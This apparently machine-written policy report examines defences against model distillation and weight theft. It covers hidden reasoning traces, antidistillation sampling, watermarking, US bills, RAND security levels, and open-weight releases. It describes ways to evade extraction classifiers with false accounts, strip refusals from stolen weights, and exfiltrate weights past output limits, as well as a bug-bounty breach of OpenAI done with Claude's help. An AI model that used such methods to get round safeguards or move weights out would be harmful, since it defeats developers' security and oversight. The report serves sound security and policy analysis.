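When companies change a model's output to stop distillation, they most often withhold the reasoning trace. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI shows only summaries of its reasoning models' traces and that Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4.

Anthropic tested how much summarizing a model's reasoning hinders distillation. It trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. In the reported results, the first scored 80.4 percent and the second 71.8 percent. The 8.6-point gap is useful to a defender, but the student trained on summaries still fixed about 72 percent of the bugs. The report doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so it is unclear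 how much of the improvement the summaries prevented.

Hiding a reasoning trace protects it only if users cannot get the model to reveal it. Anthropic therefore added more controls in 2026. API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation with its newest models, a restriction the company calls preserved thinking. Older models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage classifier looks for and blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits.

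Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that these methods cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. This is the largest reported effect for a defence in actual use, but it is Anthropic's own estimate and may not include extraction that the company fails to recognise.

Even a cut of this size could leave distillers with a useful amount of data. Lambert estimates that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The same reduction would have left 1.5 to 40 billion, and DeepSeek's whole dataset for distilling R1 had about 4.3 billion. The comparison is rough, because the reduction applies to later campaigns and mainly to reasoning, but it shows why defenders need to cut the amount collected by closer to 99 percent than 90 percent.

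Some of these protections also burden honest users, who lose a way to check how the model reached its answer. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million honest ones. Since September, the company has charged for blocked requests. It also warns developers that they may need to change software that rewrites earlier turns of a conversation, for instance to shorten it.

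It is much harder to hide a model's working when the customer has asked for it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mathematical proof. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful to a copier, but also less useful to a researcher who needs it.

### Altering the text

Some researchers have tried to keep the reasoning visible while making it less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method, which changes how the teacher model chooses tokens as it writes. At many points in a solution, several next tokens would do almost equally well. The method favours the ones that would be bad for a student model to learn from.

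The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It first works out which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on a chosen benchmark. It then saves a second copy of the proxy with that change applied at a tiny size, ε. For every possible next token x, the provider compares the two copies:

Δ(x) = [log p_worse(x) − log p_proxy(x)] / ε

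A positive Δ means that the worsened copy gives the token a higher probability than the original does. Training a model on a token changes its weights so that the token becomes more probable. If the token has a positive Δ, that change tends to push the proxy towards its worse version, and the provider hopes it will do the same to the copier's student. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

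exp[ log p_teacher(x) / τ + λ Δ(x) ]

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally. Suppose that τ is 1, the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now prefers the second token. A token that it considered absurd would need a far larger bonus to appear. The extra computing is modest, since the provider only has to run the two small proxies alongside the teacher.

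Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, so the defence had to work on a model family it was not built for. They could set λ so that the teacher still answered 70 percent of the questions correctly, while students trained on its traces did worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the text more random, had the same effect on students only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent.

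For honest users, 70 percent is still a loss. Libon and colleagues report that, on primary-school mathematics problems, the student's accuracy falls by about 40 percent when the teacher's falls by 20 percent. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 percent relative fall would probably stop a company from using the method. The teacher's answers can also get worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In tests for *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), the altered teacher sometimes reached the right answer after switching to another language halfway through an English question.

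Diao and colleagues avoid this drawback by controlling the random numbers the teacher uses to choose among tokens, without changing the tokens' probabilities. Their method groups questions by meaning, then sets the random numbers according to the group and how many questions the account has already asked in it. An individual user gets new random numbers every time, so the answers are as good and as varied as before. But when fifty accounts each ask their first question on a subject, they all get the same random numbers and therefore similar answers.

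A copier with many accounts thus collects many near-duplicates. In the simplest version of the theory, if K accounts ask T questions each, the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With linked random numbers, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so with fifty accounts the gap is about seven times as large as it would otherwise be.

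The measured effect was smaller. Training on ordinary answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on primary-school mathematics from 43.6 to 73.4 percent, and training on linked answers raised it to 62.7 percent. Across five combinations of student and test in mathematics and programming, the students kept 56 to 81 percent of their usual improvement. Diao and colleagues expect the method to work best against a copier who wants one narrow skill. They note that it would reduce the variety of answers for legitimate users with many accounts, such as academics running large evaluations, and suggest a separate form of access for them.

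Simpler changes to the text have done worse. *DistillGuard* tested nine defences by applying each to the same 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, then fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on the resulting answers. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of defence.

| Defence | Student, mathematics (%) | Student, coding (%) | Student, chat (out of 10) | Fall in the teacher's own mathematics score |
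|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% |

Removing the reasoning was the only measure that seriously reduced the student model's performance, and it did so only in mathematics. Coding scores hardly changed, perhaps because finished code contains most of its logic.

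The experiment is weaker evidence against the defences than it looks. The student was already a capable model before this training, so it may have had little to gain even from the undefended answers, and the defences would then have had little improvement to prevent. The 84 percent fall in the teacher's score is also unlikely to occur in commercial reasoning models. The teacher did its reasoning in the answer itself, whereas a model that reasons privately first can give the same final answer whether or not its owner shows the reasoning.

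Most published tests also assume that a copier asks each question once and trains on every answer. Libon and colleagues found that whether antidistillation sampling appeared to work depended on this assumption, and they worry that policymakers could rely on a defence tested only against weak attackers. Javaheri and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning can restore what a defence removed. Any serious developer does such training anyway, so scores taken straight after distillation probably overstate the protection.

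Companies have nonetheless started to alter what their models receive and return. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code showed Anthropic's API could silently add fake tool descriptions to some sessions. If a provider applies a hidden measure like this to the wrong account, a paying customer may get worse results without learning why.

### Proving it afterwards

A watermark may help a provider prove that someone trained on its model's answers, though it does not prevent the training. The provider uses a secret key to make certain word choices slightly more frequent. Diao and colleagues cite 2024 research in which traces of a watermark survived in a student model even when only a small part of its training data was watermarked.

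Other tests can detect distillation without a mark. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained one set of small models on a teacher's reasoning and another set on reference answers alone. They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, which showed what scores to expect from distilled and independent models. With a Qwen teacher and Llama students, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, so it should wrongly flag about one independent model in fifty. Real suspects are harder to test because the tester doesn't know what else they were trained on.

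Proof of this kind is useful only if someone can act on it, which is a matter for law and diplomacy.

### Keeping the model back

An owner can prevent outsiders from distilling its model by not selling access to it. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release because it could attack computer systems. A small group of known customers is far easier to monitor than the public, and outsiders would have to break in to copy a model that never leaves the company.

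Everyone else has to use a weaker model, and the company loses sales that would help pay for the next one. The protection may also be brief. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that five months later an American developer found a new open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Zhipu could have reached that level through its own research or by distilling other American models on sale, so withholding one model may do little while others nearly as capable remain available.

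### What the law covers

No American law prohibits training one model on another's outputs. The companies prohibit it in their terms of service, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. The usual remedies are to close the account or sue for breach, and neither is much of a threat to a foreign company that signed up through an intermediary under a false name.

Other laws are poorly suited to distillation cases. American copyright protects works by human authors, so a model's answers are a weak basis for a claim. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes problems with two more laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, but prosecutors can seldom reach defendants abroad. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner would have to show that particular outputs gave the rival model its abilities, and the evidence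 on the Chinese models does not establish this.

The White House's science office addressed distillation in an April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4. The memo classed foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. In a cable the same month, the State Department told American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, but neither document made distillation a crime.

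The main bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. As introduced on 15 April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also get round access controls, use false credentials or break terms that forbid training another model this way. The definition excludes training that the owner permits. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, or from how closely they follow another model's development.

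The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the sellers of fraudulent accounts, and would then publish a list of the attackers. The president could freeze their American assets. Officials would also decide whether to put companies caught after that first assessment on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It has not become law. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) that it would buy time to develop American models safely. Its practical effect might be small, since the Congressional Budget Office expects it to require the equivalent of five full-time staff and to affect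 very few additional people or companies (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

Critics object most to the definition of an attack. Breaking a company's terms of service is enough to meet it, so a private contract that the company can rewrite at any time would determine who faces federal sanctions. The definition also covers attacks by any foreign person, so it could in principle apply to a Canadian university team with no connection to China. Yam News reports proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company, and to protect open-source development and safety research.

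Lambert's essay *The Distillation Panic* makes a broader form of this objection. He argues that talk of "distillation attacks" confuses a standard technique with its abuse, and that rules based on this confusion would hurt American developers of open models, who routinely train on other models' outputs. H.R. 8283 applies only to foreigners, so it would not sanction these developers, but it would give more weight to contract terms that also forbid them to build competing models. American developers are more likely to obey those terms than a company that already uses false accounts. A law aimed at the false accounts would address most of his concern and still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

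A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define distillation attacks in a way that separates them from the ordinary sharing of open models, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

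The accusers' own conduct weakens their case with some audiences. Writers, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. The companies generally answer that such training is fair use, and a distiller could say something similar about text it had paid for. This makes it harder for the companies to argue that training on someone else's output is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse the use of false accounts or affect whether copied models are dangerous.

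### Sanctions and chips

By mid-October 2026 the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). David Sacks, the adviser who had accused DeepSeek in 2025, suggested that the companies' own defences reduced the need for the government to step in. In November the House Homeland Security Committee recommended penalising illicit extraction. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to hold back its models.

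The effect of a listing is uncertain. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, and American agencies still accuse it of distilling American models. The list restricts what American companies may export to Zhipu, but not what Zhipu can buy from a reseller in a third country.

Chip controls instead limit what a copier can do with the answers it collects. A student model still needs a pre-trained base and a great deal of reinforcement learning, both of which require chips. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. If the defence bill passes, Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip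 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### What a consolidation regime could tighten

A regime with one or a few authorised developers could do the most to control access. It could require every seller, including cloud platforms and resellers, to verify its customers and report suspicious patterns to a single body. That body could then see whole distillation campaigns, of which each company now sees only a fragment. The regime could also hold every provider to the same standard. Anthropic argues that copiers will otherwise move to the model with the weakest defences. But these measures would end anonymous use, let a central body see many people's requests, and exclude honest users who live in a barred country or cannot prove who they are.

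If the regime were a treaty that included China, Chinese authorities would have to police their own companies. No American company or court can police them now, and Chinese officials have so far made no concrete commitments.

Changing a model's outputs is less promising. Competition now limits how far a company can degrade its answers, since customers can go elsewhere. A sole supplier would not have that constraint, so a regime could impose stronger versions of these methods. But users would certainly get worse answers, and the protection may not survive the copier's further training. Hiding the reasoning harms users less and already has some measured effect, so it is the better candidate for a general rule.

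Withholding the strongest models would be the most effective step, but it would also do the most harm to legitimate users. Without competitors, an authorised project would be under less pressure to release anything, and it could restrict its best model to a few hundred vetted organisations. Hospitals, small companies and researchers outside that group would have to use a weaker model, possibly for years. The more useful the withheld model was, the more they would lose and the more an excluded developer would gain by stealing its weights.

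## Stealing a model's weights

An owner can stop outsiders from distilling a model by keeping it off the market, but the model still exists as files that someone could copy. Weight theft means copying those files without permission, by breaking into the owner's computer systems, gaining physical access to the machines or working through an employee. The owner keeps its own copy and may never notice the theft.

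### Weights, code and methods

Weights are the only AI company secret that amounts to a working model. Other secrets include source code, such as the programs that train and run models, and training methods, which researchers keep partly in documents and partly in their heads. Someone who steals either still has to train a model to benefit from it. Some companies also design their own chips, but a stolen design is useless to anyone who cannot get the chip manufactured.

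*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the value of stolen weights with that of stolen methods. Weights give the thief a capability it can use immediately, whereas a method gives it nothing at first but can improve every model it trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before it was published would have gained no new model, but could have made each of its own models much more useful.

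From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a thief who obtained a year's worth of improvements could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the compute. That helps a developer with large clusters and good engineers. An outsider with a few hundred chips could do little with a frontier model's training methods, but it could run the model if it had the weights.

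Weights are easier to guard than methods. The files are huge and few employees need to read them directly, so a company can keep them on a small number of protected servers. A valuable method may fit into a few sentences, and participants in the RAND study warned that it could leak in a conversation at a party.

### What the thief gains and still lacks

A developer that steals a model's weights escapes the restrictions that companies place on users. It can read the full reasoning that an API would hide and see the model's probability for every possible token, which on-policy distillation requires. It could then use the stolen model to teach smaller ones much more effectively than an API customer can. It can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and use it for surveillance or weapons research, and the owner can't monitor the requests or cut off access.

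*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things a thief who has the weights still needs to use the model: compute to run it, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, more employees know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the stolen files.

Running a stolen model well takes more than the weights. A very large model has to be split across many chips, and the software must schedule hundreds of requests at once. Free software does much of this for published models, but engineers might have to adapt it for a closed model with an unfamiliar design. The tools that let a model search the web or edit a codebase are also separate from the weights.

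Stolen weights offer little guidance on how to build a successor. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that they reveal the architecture but little else of value to researchers. He considers one exception, in which the model was trained on its developer's internal documents and a thief could question it about the company's methods. A reader of the essay doubted that current models contain such information. Either way, the thief does not get the training data, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning or the staff who know which experiments failed.

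Without these, a stolen model falls behind quickly. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year and methods improve about threefold, so effective compute, which accounts for how well developers use their compute, grows about fifteenfold. On this trend, a thief who stole the world's best model and could not improve it would, a year later, have a model with about one-fifteenth of the frontier's effective compute.

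### The chips needed to run a stolen model

To run a model at a useful speed, the thief has to fit the weights into the chips' own memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, so it needs at least 13 H100s. The chips usually come in servers of eight, and two servers would leave 280 gigabytes for the working memory that conversations need.

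| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | H100s for one copy, in whole servers | H100s for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 25 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 13 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 7 | 8 | 8,000 |

Storing each weight in fewer bits saves chips but can make the model somewhat worse.

One copy can serve many users at the same time. Suppose the stolen model resembles Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Each token then takes 2 × 35 billion, or 7 × 10¹⁰, FLOP. If sixteen chips run at a tenth of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they produce

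16 × 0.1 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ / (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 22,600 tokens per second

That is enough for about 450 conversations at 50 tokens per second each, though long conversations use more memory and would reduce the number. If the model used all trillion weights for every token, the number would be only about 16.

At $2 per chip-hour, one 8-bit copy would cost $32 an hour to run, or about $280,000 a year, which a criminal group or a small research institute could afford. A thousand copies would cost about $280 million a year, twice what MiniMax spent on research and training compute in the year to September 2025. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had chips equivalent to 1.19 million H100s, enough to hold more than 70,000 copies.

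A thief with few chips can therefore run a frontier model, but only on a small scale. A few hundred simultaneous conversations may be enough for some purposes, such as designing a weapon or looking for flaws in an enemy's software, but would not be enough to run a national AI industry.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging how well a company guards its weights comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff to military takeover. They then estimated how feasible each attack would be for five categories of attacker. Each security level (SL) on the scale describes a system that can probably stop attackers in one of these categories.

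| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professionals; capable groups with other priorities | Weights kept only on servers; security tests by outsiders |
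| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; software that makes copying harder; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; protection of weights during use; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | A completely isolated network, except for models serving customers; eight layers |

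The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. A leading state can carry out more than a hundred fourth-level operations a year, while the fifth level covers the few that get its best people and secret tools. RAND cites press reports that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A company may therefore need SL5 instead of SL4 just because its model has become much more valuable to a foreign state.

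Level 2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Level 3 addresses them partly by giving fewer people access to the weights and partly by making those people work through software that doesn't allow copying. Level 4 relies less on software, because leading states may know of many flaws that its makers have not found. It also calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or shielded while processing it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for such use.

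They agreed much less about what would stop a state. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Some said a company could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

The levels are therefore informed judgements about security, and nobody has validated the upper ones against the attackers they describe. An average across many measures could also mislead, because an attacker needs only one way in. A company with excellent defences can still lose its weights if someone leaves a second copy on a poorly protected machine.

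### How well the leading companies guard their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that this would keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

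Anthropic disputed the account, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to an exact rating, because outsiders cannot see many of the measures for level 3. It matters less for the main conclusion, which Anthropic has largely conceded.

In a risk report in August, the company treated sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It called its security inadequate for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better. It said that no frontier developer was doing well enough, but that it was investing heavily to reach an adequate level. Its present target is thus close to RAND's level 3, and its stated ambition is higher. The present target may fall short of level 3 on insiders, depending on whom the company counts as sophisticated.

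An earlier outside estimate was similar. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher guessed that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of level 4. The researcher stressed that no company had published its level.

Higher security would slow the companies down. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen saying that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. All of these measures would hinder researchers who need to inspect and modify a model every day. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more. Rosen also wants the government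 to help by sharing classified threat assessments.

*Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, says that a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt. It also describes the companies' security teams as trying not to slow development. Competition makes delay risky, because a company that accepts six months of slower research to reach level 4 may find that its rivals' models have overtaken the one it was protecting.

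### Slowing the files down

Because weights are large, a defender can try to limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection, and one terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
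| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A limit of 1 megabit per second would be enough for the 450 conversations in the earlier example, because text takes up very little space. A token of English is about four characters, or 32 bits, so a conversation at 50 tokens per second needs about 1,600 bits per second. All 450 would need about 0.7 megabits per second.

The limit has to apply to each small group of machines separately. A thousand copies of the model would together send out about 720 megabits of text per second, and a thief who could use a connection of that capacity would copy out a terabyte in about three hours. Some legitimate work also needs far more capacity than conversation does, such as producing images or video, or moving the weights themselves between data centres.

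RAND's experts disagreed about limits on output. Some called them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. Some of this disagreement may arise because the limits suit a finished model that answers questions in text much better than a research cluster where people are still changing the model.

Compression weakens this defence, because a thief can shrink the files considerably before sending them and accept a slow or imperfect reconstruction afterwards.

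A slow transfer also helps the model's owner only if someone notices it or the model loses its value in the meantime. RAND observes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a 93-day transfer could finish unnoticed. But AI advances quickly, and the owner might have released a better model by then. Network limits don't stop someone from copying the files to a portable drive and walking out, so RAND's level 5 also controls what people can carry out of the room.

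### What people have taken so far

The known cases differ mainly in what the person obtained.

| Case | What the person obtained | How |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights of a Meta research model | Someone posted files that Meta had shared with researchers |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Details of AI designs | A hacker got into an internal discussion forum |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model, in compressed form | A customer's employee leaked them |
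| Linwei Ding, indicted 2024 | Google trade secrets about chips and data-centre software, according to prosecutors | An employee copied files |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | Limited access to OpenAI's code | Authorised security testers broke in |

Only the LLaMA and Mistral cases involved weights. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about two weeks anyone could download it. Mistral, a French developer, had shared its model with early customers before it leaked. RAND cites these two cases when it says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked beyond recovery. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's own systems. They mostly show that a developer loses control of a model once it hands copies to others. An authorised project would also have to consider this before letting a hospital or a foreign ministry run its model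 on their own machines.

Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best-known insider. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* says he was charged with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Information about chips and data centres could help a developer train and run models more cheaply, but it would not by itself give the developer the abilities of Google's models.

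The Hacktron case came closest to the core of a leading company. Hacktron, a three-person security firm, was taking part in OpenAI's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. With help from Anthropic's Claude, it got into some of OpenAI's internal systems in less than 72 hours. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), the team says it reached the internal code repository. OpenAI said the team read a limited amount of code and file information and made some changes to code, but did not have access to everything. Hacktron stopped once it realised how sensitive the data was, and OpenAI paid it $6,500.

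The repository contained much of OpenAI's software but no weights, according to 凤凰网's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), a Chinese news report on the intrusion. Keeping the two apart is basic good practice. The case is therefore not evidence that Hacktron could have taken a model, but it does suggest that attackers are improving. RAND's levels are based on the assumption that a small team has limited capabilities, and here three people with AI subscriptions did work that might once have needed more senior specialists. If that becomes common, the same defences will stop fewer attackers than RAND estimated in 2024. OpenAI seems to have taken the warning seriously. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they found and fixed some serious problems.

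### No confirmed theft

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading American developer's current weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a government-backed effort would involve, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Even if that is true, an agent inside a company might have access to its methods or internal discussions but not its weights.

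The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. A victim may not know about a theft, or may choose not to disclose it. OpenAI told its employees and board about the 2023 forum hack but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* reports that executives also didn't inform the police, because they did not think a foreign government was involved. The public learned of the hack from the press the following year.

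A made-up example shows how little silence proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that one such theft in five would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 26 percent:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26

If four in five thefts would have become public, the estimate would fall to about 8 percent. The first assumption is closer to what RAND's experts said about states. A thief who posts the weights online or sells access to the model is much more likely to attract attention.

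MiniMax paid for millions of Claude's answers through false accounts, which would have made little sense if it already had Claude's weights. This is some further evidence that the companies accused of distillation did not have the models they were copying. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence agencies, which could hold a stolen model without sharing it with commercial developers.

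### Theft compared with distillation

Some people argue that a state has little reason to steal a model's weights when it can distil the model. Distillation is cheap, and it is easier to deny than theft because the traffic passes through resellers and the technique is ordinary. CNAS points out that it also bypasses the insider-threat programmes and other defences that American companies have built to protect their weights. A copier can repeat it whenever a better model becomes available, whereas a theft may work only once. Banerjee suggests that a company would tighten its security after losing a model, though he suspects that attackers would get further chances.

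This argument is strong for a company that wants to sell a competitive product. A commercial developer that used stolen weights would risk exposure as soon as it offered the model to the public. Banerjee notes that the owner could prove the theft if, for example, it had trained the model in advance to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The thief would also struggle to make money. A state with few chips could not match the original developer's prices, and Banerjee doubts that other countries would pay much for a model if open-weight ones are only months behind.

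The argument is weaker for a state. RAND notes that one more operation costs a government with existing hacking teams and tools much less than building that capacity from nothing. The theft might also be as deniable as distillation if the state used the model only in secret, and it would give the state the model itself rather than an imitation.

States have several reasons to want the real thing:

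- **Unreleased models.** Nobody outside the company can distil a model that it uses only internally. Banerjee considers these the most worthwhile targets, especially if the model speeds up AI research. Faisal notes that leading AI companies have recently made undisclosed discoveries that threaten common forms of encryption. A state that stole a model capable of such work might be able to repeat it.
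- **Military and intelligence work.** A military that sends its questions to an American company reveals what it is working on, and the company can cut it off. With the weights, it can run the model on its own isolated network and train it on classified material.
- **Studying weaknesses.** If an adversary's government or army relies on a model, someone with the weights can test it as often as they like and look for situations in which it fails. Access to the internal calculations makes that search much more efficient than questioning the model through an API.

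A state could also combine the two methods by using a stolen model as the teacher for a domestic one, then releasing only the student. The owner would find this harder to prove than the use of its own weights, especially if the student's developers had also bought answers through the API.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that America's investment in AI is worthless if China can steal the weights or the key methods. This overstates the effect of stealing weights alone, because a thief would still need chips to use the model widely and would have to build the next model itself. But the claim becomes more plausible as models become more capable, because a few months with a sufficiently powerful model could be worth more to a state than years with an ordinary one.

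If a consolidation regime kept its best model for vetted customers, theft would become more attractive relative to distillation. The authorised project would become a top-priority target and need level 5 security. In 2024 RAND thought it impossible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and said the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. A project without rivals could accept slower research and avoid much of this problem by keeping its model on an isolated network, but very few people could then use it.

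## Building on openly released weights

Several developers publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download. The best of these models trail the best closed models (those available only through an API or an app) by a few months on most measures. An excluded developer can build on them without stealing anything, and usually without breaking any rules, but depends on what others choose to publish.

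### Open weights and open source

An open-weight release consists of the weights, the code needed to run them, and a licence that sets out what users may do. The usual definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included that information about the data. Olmo 3 and Apertus do come with their data and code, but they are research models well below the frontier.

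An outsider who has only a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The training data and code would also help the outsider learn how to build the next one. Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is a typical open-weight release. Its licence allows almost any use, but Willison points out that the company describes the training data only in general terms, as public internet content and some third-party datasets.

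Some stricter licences forbid particular uses or large commercial deployments. These restrictions can matter a great deal to a company that takes legal advice, but may have little effect on a foreign army.

### What a download saves, and what a developer can do next

A developer who downloads a finished model skips all of its pre-training and most of its post-training. Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token:

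6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the H800 prices assumed in the first section, that computing would cost about $19 million to $38 million, and the experiments behind it probably cost more. Anyone can now get the result for free, but they still need chips to run it. Smaller models need less hardware but are weaker. Mozilla found that, on one widely used index, the best open model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

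Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to change a downloaded model. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines asked the model Inkling to fine-tune itself so that it would never use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it on the company's servers and checked the result, all in about 27 minutes.

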